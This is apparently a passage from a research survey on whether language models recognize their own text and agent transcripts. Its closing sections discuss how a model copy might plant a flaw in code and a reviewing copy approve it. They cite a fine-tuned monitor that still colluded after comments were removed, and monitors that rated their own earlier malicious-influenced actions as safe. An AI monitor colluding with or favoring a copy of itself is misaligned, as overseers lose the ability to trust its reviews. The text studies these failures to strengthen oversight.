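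They worded the question in four ways. The plain version asked whether the model had generated the messages or someone had inserted them. The second didn't mention insertion. The third mentioned a possible attack and asked the model to reason before answering, and the fourth explained in detail how such an attack works. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent for three of the models.

| Model | Transcripts | Plain | Insertion not mentioned | Reasoning first | Detailed explanation |
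|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | software | 80.0 | 53.7 | 52.2 | 76.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | agent tasks | 50.0 | 49.8 | 63.8 | 73.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | chats | 52.3 | 55.2 | 50.5 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | software | 54.3 | 52.7 | 78.0 | 86.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | agent tasks | 49.3 | 45.7 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | chats | 49.8 | 49.3 | 52.5 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | software | 41.0 | 42.2 | 55.0 | 58.2 |
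| GPT-5.2 | agent tasks | 73.0 | 49.9 | 64.0 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | chats | 74.0 | 53.5 | 65.8 | 72.9 |

Averaged over the four questions, Opus 4.5 scored 66% on software and 53% on chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 49% on software and 67% on chats. This reversal would be odd if each model had a general ability to recognize its own work. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models used whatever cues were available in each set, such as the format of the tool calls or the length of the run. In the chats and agent tasks, even the user's messages could contain cues, because the model playing the user adapted them to the assistant's replies.

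One of these cues was success, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a software run as their own if it had solved the task. In one case, after reading a Claude Sonnet 4.5 run that ended with a passing test, Gemini answered, "I remember the whole thinking process." This resembles the quality heuristic in prose, except that a test result makes quality much more obvious.

Balanced accuracy doesn't remove this kind of bias. Suppose a model claims successful runs at a rate $a$ and failed runs at a rate $b$, whoever produced them. If a share $s$ of its own runs succeed and a share $t$ of the others' do, then

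$$BA = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,1 + (a-b)(s-t)\,].$$

If $a$ were 0.8 and $b$ were 0.4 (invented values), a model that succeeds 70% of the time, compared with 40% for its rivals, would score 56% without recognizing anything. A model that fails more often than its rivals would score below 50%. This may partly explain GPT-5.2's 41% on software, but confirming it would require separate scores for successful and failed runs.

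Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, denied producing nearly all the software runs, including most of its own successful ones. Its reluctance to claim its work depended heavily on how the researchers asked. Its score of 54% on the plain question fits this pattern, but to reach 86% with the detailed explanation, it must have claimed at least 73% of its own runs, because rejecting all the others would bring its score only to 50%.

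### The hidden tag

The clearest case of a false cue came from Inspect, the software that Wang and colleagues used to run their tests. OpenAI's server gives each message GPT-5.2 writes an identifier, which Inspect saves. When Inspect reloaded these transcripts and sent them to certain other models, it encoded the identifier and added it in a tag at the end of the assistant's message. Inspect's viewer didn't show the tag, although it was in the text the model received.

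In one explanation, Opus 4.5 cited the tag and wrote that it wouldn't put hidden tracking data into its replies to users. Its answer, "not me", was correct, but the tag would have let a reader who knew nothing about how Opus or GPT-5.2 writes reach the same answer. Anyone who saw only the answer might have taken it for self-recognition.

The researchers then removed the tags and repeated the test. On chats, Opus's attribution rate, which appears to be the share of transcripts it disowned, fell from 34% to 10%. On software tasks it rose from 43% to 51%, a difference of only four transcripts out of the 47 in each condition. The rate for agent tasks hardly changed. The tags therefore accounted for most of the apparent recognition in chats, but they can't explain Opus's better results on software.

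Removing such a tag changes the text much less than paraphrasing does, since it alters none of the words that either model wrote. A paraphraser would probably delete the tag too, so an experimenter who found that recognition fell after paraphrase could easily attribute the drop to the change in style when the missing tag caused it. Wang and colleagues recommend checking the raw text that reaches the model instead of relying on what a viewer displays.

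### Identifying agents by their actions

Outside classifiers can also identify an agent by the order of its actions, which has little to do with wording. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) compared ten coding agents on SWE-bench tasks by the order in which they searched, read, edited and tested. A classifier identified the agent behind a new transcript 85.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when the test tasks were kept out of training, so it hadn't just memorized how each agent solved particular tasks.

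The method treats a transcript somewhat as a language model's tokenizer treats text. It starts with basic actions, finds the most common adjacent pair, and replaces that pair with a single unit. For example, in the invented run "search, read, edit, test, edit, test, submit", the pair "edit, test" occurs twice, so the run becomes "search, read, edit+test, edit+test, submit". Repeating this across all the transcripts builds longer units out of common routines. Oderinwale stopped at 192 units, the number that matched the agents best, and described each agent by how often it used each one.

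Some habits are visible even in pairs of consecutive actions. For Claude 4, 60% of all transitions between actions were from reading one file to reading another, five times the baseline rate. GPT-4o went from running a test to editing unusually often. An agent combining DeepSeek-V3 with the Moatless scaffold often submitted its work right after an edit, at almost 16 times the baseline rate.

A scaffold, or harness, is the program that gives a model its tools and controls what happens after each step. The 85.7% is hard to interpret because Oderinwale's agents differ in scaffold as well as in model. Seven use the same scaffold, SWE-agent, and the other three each have their own. Agentless, one of those three, follows a fixed routine of about 13 steps whatever the task. The classifier identified such agents almost perfectly, but it may have recognized the routine rather than the model. GPT-4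 and Claude 3 Opus, which both ran in SWE-agent, were the hardest to tell apart.

Oderinwale scored the difference between the agents' habits from 0 (identical patterns) to 1 (nothing in common). The same model in two scaffolds differed by 0.53, about as much as different generations of one model family (0.52). A small model trained on Claude 3.7's transcripts differed from Claude 3.7 by only 0.25. An agent's habits can therefore change with the scaffold, and a model can learn them from another model's transcripts.

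Models also show distinct patterns of behavior when they run in the same harness. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave 24 recent models small coding tasks in three harnesses and trained a separate classifier for each harness. The tasks tested whether an agent checks its work, how it reacts to a temporary failure, and what it does when a test contradicts its instructions. The classifiers identified the right model 91 to 99% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing. On one task, DeepSeek V4-Pro edited the file and replied, Kimi K2.7 reread the file after editing it, and MiniMax M3 ran the tests.

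### Whether these habits would survive rewording

Paraphrasing an agent's messages without changing its steps preserves the sequence of actions, which can help identify the model. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) gave six older models awkward strings of characters that tended to cause errors when passed to a tool, and recorded how each model tried to repair the error. The researchers had told the models to pass themselves off as GPT-4o. A classifier that used the order of the repairs identified the model 96% of the time, compared with 77% for one that only counted repairs of each kind and 30% for one based on writing style.

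Wang, Xie and colleagues came closest to testing rewording directly. In a smaller experiment with six models, they applied a fixed transformation to the final message of each run. Their classifier performed exactly as well as before, while one that compares the text of responses lost 67 percentage points in one harness and 33 in another. But they did not change the messages between actions, and their classifier uses some features of those messages, such as how the agent describes its plans.

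Changing what an agent does hides its identity better than changing what it says, at least until a classifier is retrained on the new behavior. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to identify 14 models from their clicks, scrolling and timing on websites. When they told the models to follow a set procedure on a shopping site, the classifier's F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.44. After retraining on transcripts made under the same instruction, it reached 0.96. The models still differed in how they carried out the procedure, but the original classifier had not been trained on those differences. Switching to another harness also reduced accuracy, to near chance, until the training data included transcripts from both.

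Shortening a transcript removes evidence. Across four sets of tasks, Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier had an average F1 of 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, compared with 0.75 for complete transcripts.

Summarizing a transcript would probably remove more information than paraphrasing it. For example, one agent might read three files, make one edit and run the tests, while another reads one file and then alternates twice between editing and testing. A step-by-step paraphrase would preserve this difference. A summary might describe both runs as "read the relevant code, fixed the bug and tested the fix", which omits the order and repetition that the classifiers depend on.

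No published study seems to have paraphrased or summarized whole agent transcripts and then asked the model that produced them whether they were its own, or to have shown a model only its sequence of actions. As with prose and code, the classifiers had labeled examples, whereas a model reading one transcript would already have to know its own habits, such as rereading a file after editing it. Wang and colleagues' results on software tasks don't show whether any model knows its habits, because their transcripts included the wording, the actions and the outcome together. Testing each model on the same runs with the messages removed, and again with them reworded, would show which of these it uses.

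## Training a model to recognize itself

Most models that haven't been trained for the task do little better than guess when they see a single text and have to say whether they wrote it, but a small amount of training can improve this. In 2024, GPT-3.5's accuracy on one set of news summaries rose from chance to about 96% after training on 500 examples. In 2026, three open-weight models were trained on only 80 examples at a time, and some of what they learned carried over to questions and kinds of text that weren't in the training. For unaltered text, the weakness seems to be largely a lack of training. No published study seems to have tested whether a trained model would still recognize its text after a paraphrase.

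### Five hundred examples

Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on their pairwise test. Each pair contained the model's own summary and one from a person or another model, and the model learned to answer with the number of its own. The researchers trained on either BBC or CNN articles and tested on new articles from both. The table shows the average probability, in percent, that GPT-3.5 gave to its own summary when asked which one it wrote (recognition) and which one it preferred (preference).

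| Trained on | Examples | Recognition, BBC | Preference, BBC | Recognition, CNN | Preference, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 53.5 | 58.2 | 48.1 | 43.1 |
| BBC | 2 | 63.1 | 61.8 | 45.3 | 37.6 |
| BBC | 10 | 67.4 | 65.7 | 48.9 | 42.1 |
| BBC | 500 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| CNN | 2 | 62.0 | 58.7 | 49.7 | 42.3 |
| CNN | 10 | 64.9 | 62.7 | 58.7 | 48.7 |
| CNN | 500 | 76.4 | 78.7 | 95.9 | 97.0 |

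Training on two examples raised recognition on BBC articles by about 10 points. After training on 500, GPT-3.5 did very well on the collection it was trained on and fairly well on the other. The paper states that Llama 2 also passed 90%, but its detailed results show no more than 79.3% after 500 examples. Those results may contain errors, since they list a version of Llama 2 trained to always answer "1" at 94.9% on CNN articles. That version should score 50%, because every pair appears in both orders.

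A model that always trains against the same other models could succeed by learning to reject their styles, without learning anything about its own. One of the paper's tests compared how readily GPT-3.5 claimed its own summaries and Claude 2's, with 50% meaning equally readily. The training examples included no Claude 2 summaries. After training on CNN articles, GPT-3.5's score against Claude 2 on new CNN articles rose from 49.8% to 80.6%, so it had learned more than how to reject the models it trained against. In the same test with BBC articles, after BBC training, the score rose only from 50.5% to 59.7%.

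The models' preference for their own summaries rose almost linearly with their ability to recognize them, and Panickssery and colleagues take this as evidence that recognizing a text as its own leads a judge to favor it. To check that fine-tuning itself wasn't responsible, they also trained models to pick the summary that was longer, had more vowels or was more readable. These models showed the same relationship between recognition and preference, which the researchers see as support for their explanation.

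But the control models' results also suggest a different explanation. After GPT-3.5 had learned to pick the longer CNN summary, its recognition score was 16.9% and its preference score was 18.8%. It had apparently kept picking the longer summary whatever the question, and its own was presumably the shorter one. A model trained to pick its own summary might likewise keep picking it when the next question has the same layout and the same two possible answers. If so, some of the rise in preference is carried over from training and is weak evidence about how recognition affects judgment.

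### Eighty examples

St. Amand and colleagues used much less data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.0 30B with LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Each training set had 100 examples. They trained on 80 of these, going through them 20 times, and used the other 20 to check progress. When the test showed one text at a time, half of the examples were the model's own text.

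The models were trained to produce only the right answer, and 80 one-digit answers carry at most 80 bits of information, which is very little for describing a writing style from scratch. More likely, the training taught the models which of the differences they could already detect went with the answer "mine". Ardoin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity as it read BBC summaries of one or two sentences, without the articles. The classifier ranked a summary by Llama above a human one about 99% of the time. The closely related Llama 3 8B scored below chance when asked about similar summaries without the article. The classifier had thousands of labeled examples, but the comparison shows that a model can have much more information about who wrote a text than its answers reflect.

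To measure transfer, St. Amand and colleagues trained a model on one version of the test and tested it on the others. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, across the versions not used in training. The models in the first six rows trained on everyday chat, in various formats. Those in the last four trained with two texts in a user message, in various domains. In the two rows about quality, the figure is the change in how often a model favored its own text.

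| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen 3.0 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two texts, user message | +7 | +2 | +56 |
| One text, user message | +13 | −5 | +20 |
| Two texts, assistant turns | +7 | +7 | +50 |
| One text, assistant turn | +4 | 0 | +13 |
| Which of two texts is better | +31 | +5 | +47 |
| Does one text meet your standards | +17 | +12 | +5 |
| Article summaries | +32 | +7 | −17 |
| Code | 0 | −11 | +33 |
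| Sensitive questions | +54 | +22 | −28 |
| Everyday chat | +15 | +30 | +18 |

St. Amand and colleagues conclude that the training generally transfers, and most of their results show improvement. However, the results differed widely between the three models. Qwen improved enormously when only the format changed, but got worse at summaries and sensitive questions after training on other domains. Llama improved slightly across formats and a lot in two of the four domains. GPT-OSS hardly improved across formats. Transfer to code was weaker overall, perhaps because many habits of prose, such as opening with a compliment, have no equivalent in a program. Qwen was the exception, with a gain of 33 points.

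Qwen's accuracy rose by 56 points, so it must have started at 44% or lower, which means Qwen had been picking the wrong text more often than not. It could have gained a good deal by reversing its choices, without getting any better at telling the two texts apart.

### Effects on judging

AlpacaEval is a set of 805 varied instructions that developers use to compare models, with another model as judge. St. Amand and colleagues had each trained model rank its original version's answers alongside those of the other models. This is a harder test than Panickssery's of whether recognition affects judgment, because ranking a list of answers is less like the training question.

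After training with two chat texts in a user message, GPT-OSS ranked its own answers an average of 0.76 places higher, and Qwen 0.45. Training with one text at a time raised them less, by 0.14 and 0.37 places respectively. Other formats and domains had weaker and less consistent effects. Llama ranked its own answers lower after five of the seven kinds of training. St. Amand and colleagues suggest that this is noise, or that Llama, the smallest model, couldn't extend a choice between two options to a longer list. The second explanation fits the table, where Llama became much more likely to favor its own text when the question was a simple choice.

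The researchers didn't check whether the new rankings were less accurate. If a judge had been ranking its own answers too low, moving them up might have made its rankings more accurate.

### Training on another model's text

Training a model on authorship questions might only make it better at detecting differences in style, and it might then prefer its own texts for reasons unrelated to who wrote them. To separate this from an effect of believed authorship, St. Amand and colleagues trained models to give the wrong answer. GPT-OSS 20B learned to say that it had written Qwen 3.0 30B's texts, and Qwen learned to say that it had written those of GPT-OSS 120B, a larger model from the same family as the one in the main experiment.

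Both kinds of training require close attention to style, but they teach the model to label different texts as its own. After learning to impersonate another model, each judge ranked that model's answers higher, as expected if preference follows believed authorship. GPT-OSS moved Qwen's answers up by 1.14 places, more than it had moved its own after ordinary training, and Qwen moved those of GPT-OSS 120B up by 0.33. Closer attention to style alone would give a judge no reason to start favoring the model it had learned to impersonate.

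The false claims also transferred to new tests. In one case, after training on everyday chat, Qwen gave the trained answer 95 percentage points more often on sensitive questions, so it must have gone from almost never claiming GPT-OSS 120B's answers as its own to almost always claiming them. GPT-OSS 120B refuses most of those questions, which would have made its answers easy to spot.

These results make it unlikely that a general eye for style explains the change in ranking. They also show that the training doesn't depend on any knowledge a model has of itself, because a model can learn to call another model's style its own. It is still unclear whether the word "your" in the training question matters. A model trained to pick Qwen's texts might simply keep favoring them when it ranks answers, much as GPT-3.5 kept picking longer summaries. A useful control would be to train GPT-OSS to identify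 which text Qwen wrote and see whether it then ranks Qwen's answers just as high.

### New questions and reworded texts

Transfer across formats shows that a trained model can answer a different question about the same sort of text. Transfer across domains is harder because the topic and the type of writing change. In both cases, though, the author chose every word of the text. A paraphrase replaces those words, so success at both kinds of transfer is weak evidence that the model can recognize its own text after paraphrase.

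St. Amand and colleagues didn't control for answer length, and models differ in how much they write. If Llama had learned only that its own answers were the shorter ones, that rule would work in user messages and assistant turns, and probably for both summaries and chat. It would fail as soon as a paraphraser made the answers equally long. A rule based on phrases the model often uses would fail even sooner, but one based on which facts it includes might still work.

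Barkhordar and Thapa summarize earlier work in which a model trained to recognize its own code could still do so after researchers removed the comments. Removing comments changes code less than full normalization does.

No such result exists for prose. Panickssery and colleagues proposed paraphrasing as a way to test whether recognizing a text causes a model to prefer it in individual cases, but left this to future work, and St. Amand and colleagues didn't paraphrase their texts either. In the closest published experiment, Ardoin and colleagues planted artificial marks in a model's text. When two copies of Llama 3.1 8B had different marks, the classifier identified the right copy for 99.1% of the original texts and 89.3% of the paraphrased ones, but the model itself never answered a question about authorship.

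A proper test would have two parts. In the first, a model would train on its original texts and then try to recognize its own texts among paraphrases, as a monitor might have to do if a developer started rewording its input. In the second, it would train on the paraphrases too. The second part should be much easier, since Sun and colleagues' classifiers did well after similar training. The model could do well in the first part only if it had learned the features that survive rewording without being shown which ones do.

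### Learning it by accident

If 80 examples can change how a model answers, a developer might train a model to recognize itself without meaning to. St. Amand and colleagues raise this possibility because their training transferred to tests the models weren't trained on. They also mention ways ordinary post-training could reward the ability. For example, some attacks fill a conversation with fake assistant messages that comply with harmful requests, and a model that could recognize the messages as fake would be harder to mislead.

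There is some evidence that post-training matters. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* found that only the chat version of the model could recognize its own text, and the entropy difference that G. and Lindsey measured also emerges during post-training. Size doesn't explain which models have the internal mark for the assistant role that Li and colleagues studied. Two models with 9 billion parameters had it in every layer, while five with 27 to 36 billion lacked it. But only the first of these results comes from asking models who wrote a text, and the base model may have failed that test because base models answer most questions badly.

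The control models of Panickssery and colleagues show that unrelated training can change a recognition score. After GPT-3.5 had learned to compare the number of vowels in CNN summaries, its recognition score rose from 53.5 to 60.8% on BBC articles and fell from 48.1 to 17.6% on CNN articles. The model had probably learned a rule that happened to favor its own summaries of BBC articles and other authors' summaries of CNN articles, rather than anything about authorship. Such an accidental gain could be mistaken for self-recognition in one test and disappear in another.

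Most finished models still recognize their own outputs poorly after extensive post-training, which is the main evidence against accidental learning. Bai and colleagues speculate that companies may have trained their models to suppress self-recognition so that they wouldn't appear self-conscious. They offer no direct evidence for this, and suppression isn't needed to explain the poor scores, since ordinary post-training rarely requires a model to work out who wrote something.

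Later training can also remove this ability. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B on narrow sets of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, that make models broadly harmful. In all but one combination of model and training data, this fine-tuning reduced pairwise self-recognition to about chance, although the data had nothing to do with authorship.

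Developers might want to train self-recognition on purpose because it may reduce the misalignment caused by harmful data. In the same study, Tagade and colleagues trained the three models on 2,000 pairs of summaries, one by the model and one by Claude 2.1, before exposing them to the harmful data. Of the four kinds of preparatory training tested, only this one reduced all four measures of misalignment for GPT-4.1. It was also the most consistent across models, though not always the best. The researchers didn't test whether it made the models more partial as judges, which St. Amand and colleagues' results suggest it might.

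The most direct way to study accidental learning would be to ask a model which texts it wrote at each stage of its training. OLMo 3 32B would be a good candidate because its developers have released versions from every stage. G. and Lindsey measured entropy in those versions but didn't ask them about authorship.

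## What fragile recognition means for collusion

Suppose one copy of a model plants a flaw in some code and a second copy reviews it. Recognition helps the flaw pass review only if the reviewer recognizes the other copy's work, is disposed to favor it, and therefore approves code it would otherwise reject. If recognition depends on comments, phrasing and other features that are easy to remove, removing them seems enough to keep recognition from helping the flaw pass.

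The last step can happen through what St. Amand and colleagues call biased judgment or outright collusion. A biased reviewer rates the code as safer than it is without noticing the flaw, while a colluding reviewer finds the flaw and doesn't report it. The flaw gets through either way, but nearly all the evidence is about bias.

### How much an answer reveals

Grok 4 Fast had the highest score in Barkhordar and Thapa's individual test. On one set of exercises, it said yes to 89% of its own programs and 72% of other models'. Suppose a program is equally likely to be Grok's or someone else's. If Grok says yes, the probability that it wrote the program is

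$$P(\text{own} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.89}{0.89 + 0.72} \approx 0.55.$$

A "no" is more informative because Grok rarely gives one, and it lowers the probability from 50% to 0.11/(0.11 + 0.28), or 28%.

Several programs by the same author provide more evidence. Each "yes" multiplies the odds that Grok is the author by 0.89/0.72, or 1.24, and each "no" multiplies them by 0.11/0.28, or 0.39. If the programs really are Grok's, the logarithm of the odds grows on average by

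$$0.89 \ln\frac{0.89}{0.72} + 0.11 \ln\frac{0.11}{0.28} \approx 0.189 - 0.103 = 0.086$$

per program. Odds of ten to one require a total of $\ln 10 \approx 2.303$, which takes about 27 programs on average. Small differences in the answers matter a great deal. With 24 yeses out of 27, the odds are about ten to one that Grok wrote the programs. With 22 they are even, and with 20 they are about ten to one against.

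The calculation treats the answers as independent once the author is known, and they probably aren't. Asking about the same program again would add almost no information. When Barkhordar and Thapa repeated one of Claude Haiku's pairwise tests after six months, the model made the same choice 97.5% of the time if the two programs were in the same order.

Errors are also correlated across programs by the same author, because the answers depend on habits that run through all of that author's code. The 72% is an average over programs by Claude Haiku and DeepSeek. If Grok answered yes for 90% of Haiku's programs and 54% of DeepSeek's (invented figures), a set of Haiku's programs would look like Grok's own no matter how large it was. A reviewer that reads each program in a new conversation also can't keep a running total. The 27 is therefore a best case for the reviewer.

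The same yes-rates limit how selectively a reviewer could favor its copies. Let $f$ be the increase in its chance of approving flawed code when it believes a copy wrote it. Its approval rates for flawed code by its copies and by other models then differ by

$$f\,(0.89 - 0.72) = 0.17f.$$

Even if $f$ were 1, so that the reviewer approved everything it attributed to a copy and rejected everything else, the difference would be 17 percentage points. The reviewer would also approve 72% of other models' flawed code, so developers would see in ordinary testing that it was a bad reviewer. For a model with 50% balanced accuracy, the difference is zero whatever $f$ is. This limit holds only if favoritism follows the model's stated answer. A reviewer that responded to authorship information in its hidden states, which its answers often don't reflect, could be more selective.

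### If the fingerprint is removed

Barkhordar and Thapa call their results "moderately reassuring" for monitoring, because the models hardly recognized their own code and normalization removed most of the cues they used.

A judge may favor its copy's answer because both hold the same belief. Rewording the answer doesn't change that belief, and self-preference even rose when judges reworded their rivals' answers in their own style. Mahbub and Feng conclude that self-preference can't be eliminated completely, because a judge would have to ignore what it believes is correct. They suggest aiming for a judge that relies less on its prior beliefs.

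The same thing could happen with code. If a model wrongly treats a method as safe, one copy may use it and another may approve it, even if neither recognizes the other's output. Normalizing the code doesn't help, because the mistake is in what the program does. But this shared error explains honest mistakes better than sabotage. A copy that plants a flaw on purpose can identify it as a flaw, and a reviewer with the same knowledge should be able to as well.

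The reviewer also may not need to recognize the code as its own. A developer may tell it that a copy wrote the code, or it may assume so because developers often use one model to write and review code. If it starts out 90% sure, a "yes" as informative as Grok's would raise that only to about 92%, so removing the fingerprint would make little difference to what the reviewer believes.

Training could also make recognition much less fragile. Barkhordar and Thapa cite an experiment in which Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a monitor to recognize the code of the model it was monitoring. The monitor still colluded effectively when the comments were removed, so tests on models without this training are weak evidence about how a trained one would behave.

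### How much favoritism there is to explain

The argument also depends on judges favoring their own work. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies greatly overestimated how much they do. A judge that answered a question wrongly probably finds it hard, so it may also have trouble telling a right answer from a wrong one. If it then picks its own wrong answer, it may do so out of confusion rather than favoritism.

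To separate the two, they replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally unsuccessful answer to the same question by another model. The competing answer stayed the same. Their measure of self-preference is

$$\Delta = s(\text{own inferior answer}) - s(\text{another model's inferior answer}),$$

where $s$ is the probability that the judge picks that answer over the better one. If the judge is merely confused, it should pick both about equally often, and $\Delta$ should be close to zero.

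They applied this control to 37,448 comparisons across 16 models and nine datasets while reproducing four earlier studies. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The table shows some of the results in percent, with the fourth column calculated from the two beside it.

| Judge | Task | Picks own inferior answer | Picks another model's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
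| GPT-4 | CNN summaries | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | reading questions | 33.5 | 41.1 | −7.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | reading questions | 35.3 | 28.8 | +6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | exam questions | 62.0 | 42.7 | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | exam questions | 65.4 | 42.1 | +23.3 |

The first row comes from a reproduction of Panickssery and colleagues' study, in which GPT-4 was more likely to pick another model's inferior summary than its own. The next two rows come from a reproduction of Mahbub and Feng's study, in which Llama 4 Scout still favored its own wrong answers but Llama 3.1 8B did not. The two largest differences in the table are for large models, but each is based on fewer than 60 questions.

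The 89.6% appears to be an average of percentage reductions, some of which exceed 100% because the difference was negative. Counting those as 100% would only lower the average to about 85%. A bigger problem is that a large percentage reduction can leave a substantial bias. The control removed 64% of Llama 3.3's apparent self-preference on exam questions, but the remaining 23 points would still matter if the model were used as a judge.

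The control can also remove the effect of shared beliefs. If the other model gave the same wrong answer, the judge's belief in that answer helps both versions equally. This is right for measuring self-preference but less reassuring for oversight, because the judge still approves the wrong answer.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove differences in quality instead. Two other models scored every answer out of 10, and the researchers compared only answers whose scores differed by 0.25 or less. They measured how often each judge picked its own answer, then subtracted a baseline measured in comparisons that didn't include its answers. Across 20 models, more capable models weren't reliably less biased, and several of the most capable judges strongly favored their own answers. The matching was imperfect, since on deliberately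 difficult cases human raters agreed with the method 79.8% of the time about whether two answers were equally good.

Recent models also clearly favor their own answers to medical questions. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers with the models' names removed. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight judges favored their own answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own almost three places higher.

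Comparing how different judges rank the same answer controls for its quality but not for the judges' preferences. A model that prefers thorough answers will tend to write them and rank them highly. Judges ranked answers from their own company's models 1.27 places higher than other judges did. Since this average includes each judge's own answer, the two figures together imply that judges moved their own answers up by about 1.4 places and their sibling model's by about 1.2, relative to judges from other companies. Most of the preference therefore doesn't depend on a judge recognizing its own work in particular. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites earlier evidence that judges favor models that behave similarly to them. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families, which would address this better than rewording the answers.

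### Whether recognition causes it

Mahbub and Feng found a correlation of 0.63 between claiming an answer and preferring it, so the two share about 40% of their variance. The correlation comes from about 6,700 cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong. A judge that still believes its wrong answer has a reason to prefer it and, by their own account of shared belief, a reason to claim it. The belief could therefore produce both, without either causing the other. Mahbub and Feng's synonym swaps are better evidence of a causal link, but the effects were small.

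A cleaner test changes what the judge is told about authorship without changing the work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* does this with material that doesn't carry the models' writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story elements, such as descriptions of characters or events, from a fixed list of 200 prewritten sentences, and repeated the task 30 times. Although the models differed only in what they chose, a simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

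The same ten models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 without labels. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores, but some of those selections were popular with the other judges too. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points above the others, and nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. The average self-preference was only 0.003 points after adjusting for how popular the selections were and how strict each judge was, and excluding two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. Blind judges as a group didn't favor their own selections, even though the selections carried a signal of who had made them.

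Judges rated a selection 0.43 points higher on average when it was labeled "your own selection" than when it was labeled as the work of "another language model". The selections came in pairs that a judge had rated about equally, one its own and one another model's, and each was shown with both labels. All ten judges shifted in this direction. Six of them rated work labeled as their own higher than they had without a label, and work labeled as another model's lower.

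The true author made almost no difference in this part of the study, but this is weak evidence against recognition. The researchers chose pairs that the judge had rated about equally without labels, which removed most of any effect recognition had on those ratings. The label result is much stronger, and it partly held for research proposals, where the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

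Telling a model that it wrote an answer can therefore make it favor that answer somewhat. In Ansari and colleagues' study, labeling every answer with the real name of the model that wrote it instead reduced self-preference slightly, by 0.09 places. A model name is a weaker cue than the words "your own" because a model may not treat the name as its own.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as monitors of code and of actions such as sending emails. Telling a monitor that it had written some insecure code had little effect. Ratings under different authorship statements were usually within 0.5 points of each other on a 10-point scale. The label study found a shift of similar size, 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

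Position in the conversation mattered much more. Monitors rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier output than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve code influenced by malicious instructions. In a test on bug fixes, monitors ranked a working fix above a broken one 99% of the time in a new conversation, but only 92% when the fix was in their previous turn and 89% when they wrote and rated it in a single reply.

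The effect was strongest when the monitor had produced the action itself, and often disappeared when another model had. Khullar and colleagues take this to mean that the models recognize their own answers in some way. But a separate copy used as a monitor can be shown the code in a new conversation, which the researchers note makes these failures relatively easy to avoid. They also warn that developers who test monitors only on other models' outputs may miss the problem.

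None of these labels described the work as done by a copy of the judge. Hao and Ho found that untrained models rarely regard a copy as themselves, so a monitor might know that it is reviewing a copy's code and still treat the code as someone else's. The effect of the "your own" label would then not apply.

### Biased judging and deliberate collusion

Several experiments have measured biased judging, but they disagree about its size and causes. Khullar and colleagues report "collusion-like" failures in models that are very unlikely to be scheming. They argue that developers can't rule out such failures by showing that a model has no hidden aims, and that such a failure isn't decisive evidence of hidden aims.

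Evidence of deliberate collusion would have to show that a monitor detected a flaw and withheld it because it attributed the code to a copy of itself. A lenient score isn't enough, because a monitor that missed the flaw would give the same score. The fine-tuned monitor that Barkhordar and Thapa describe shows that a model can collude after being trained to recognize the code. No published experiment seems to show models colluding through recognition alone without such training.
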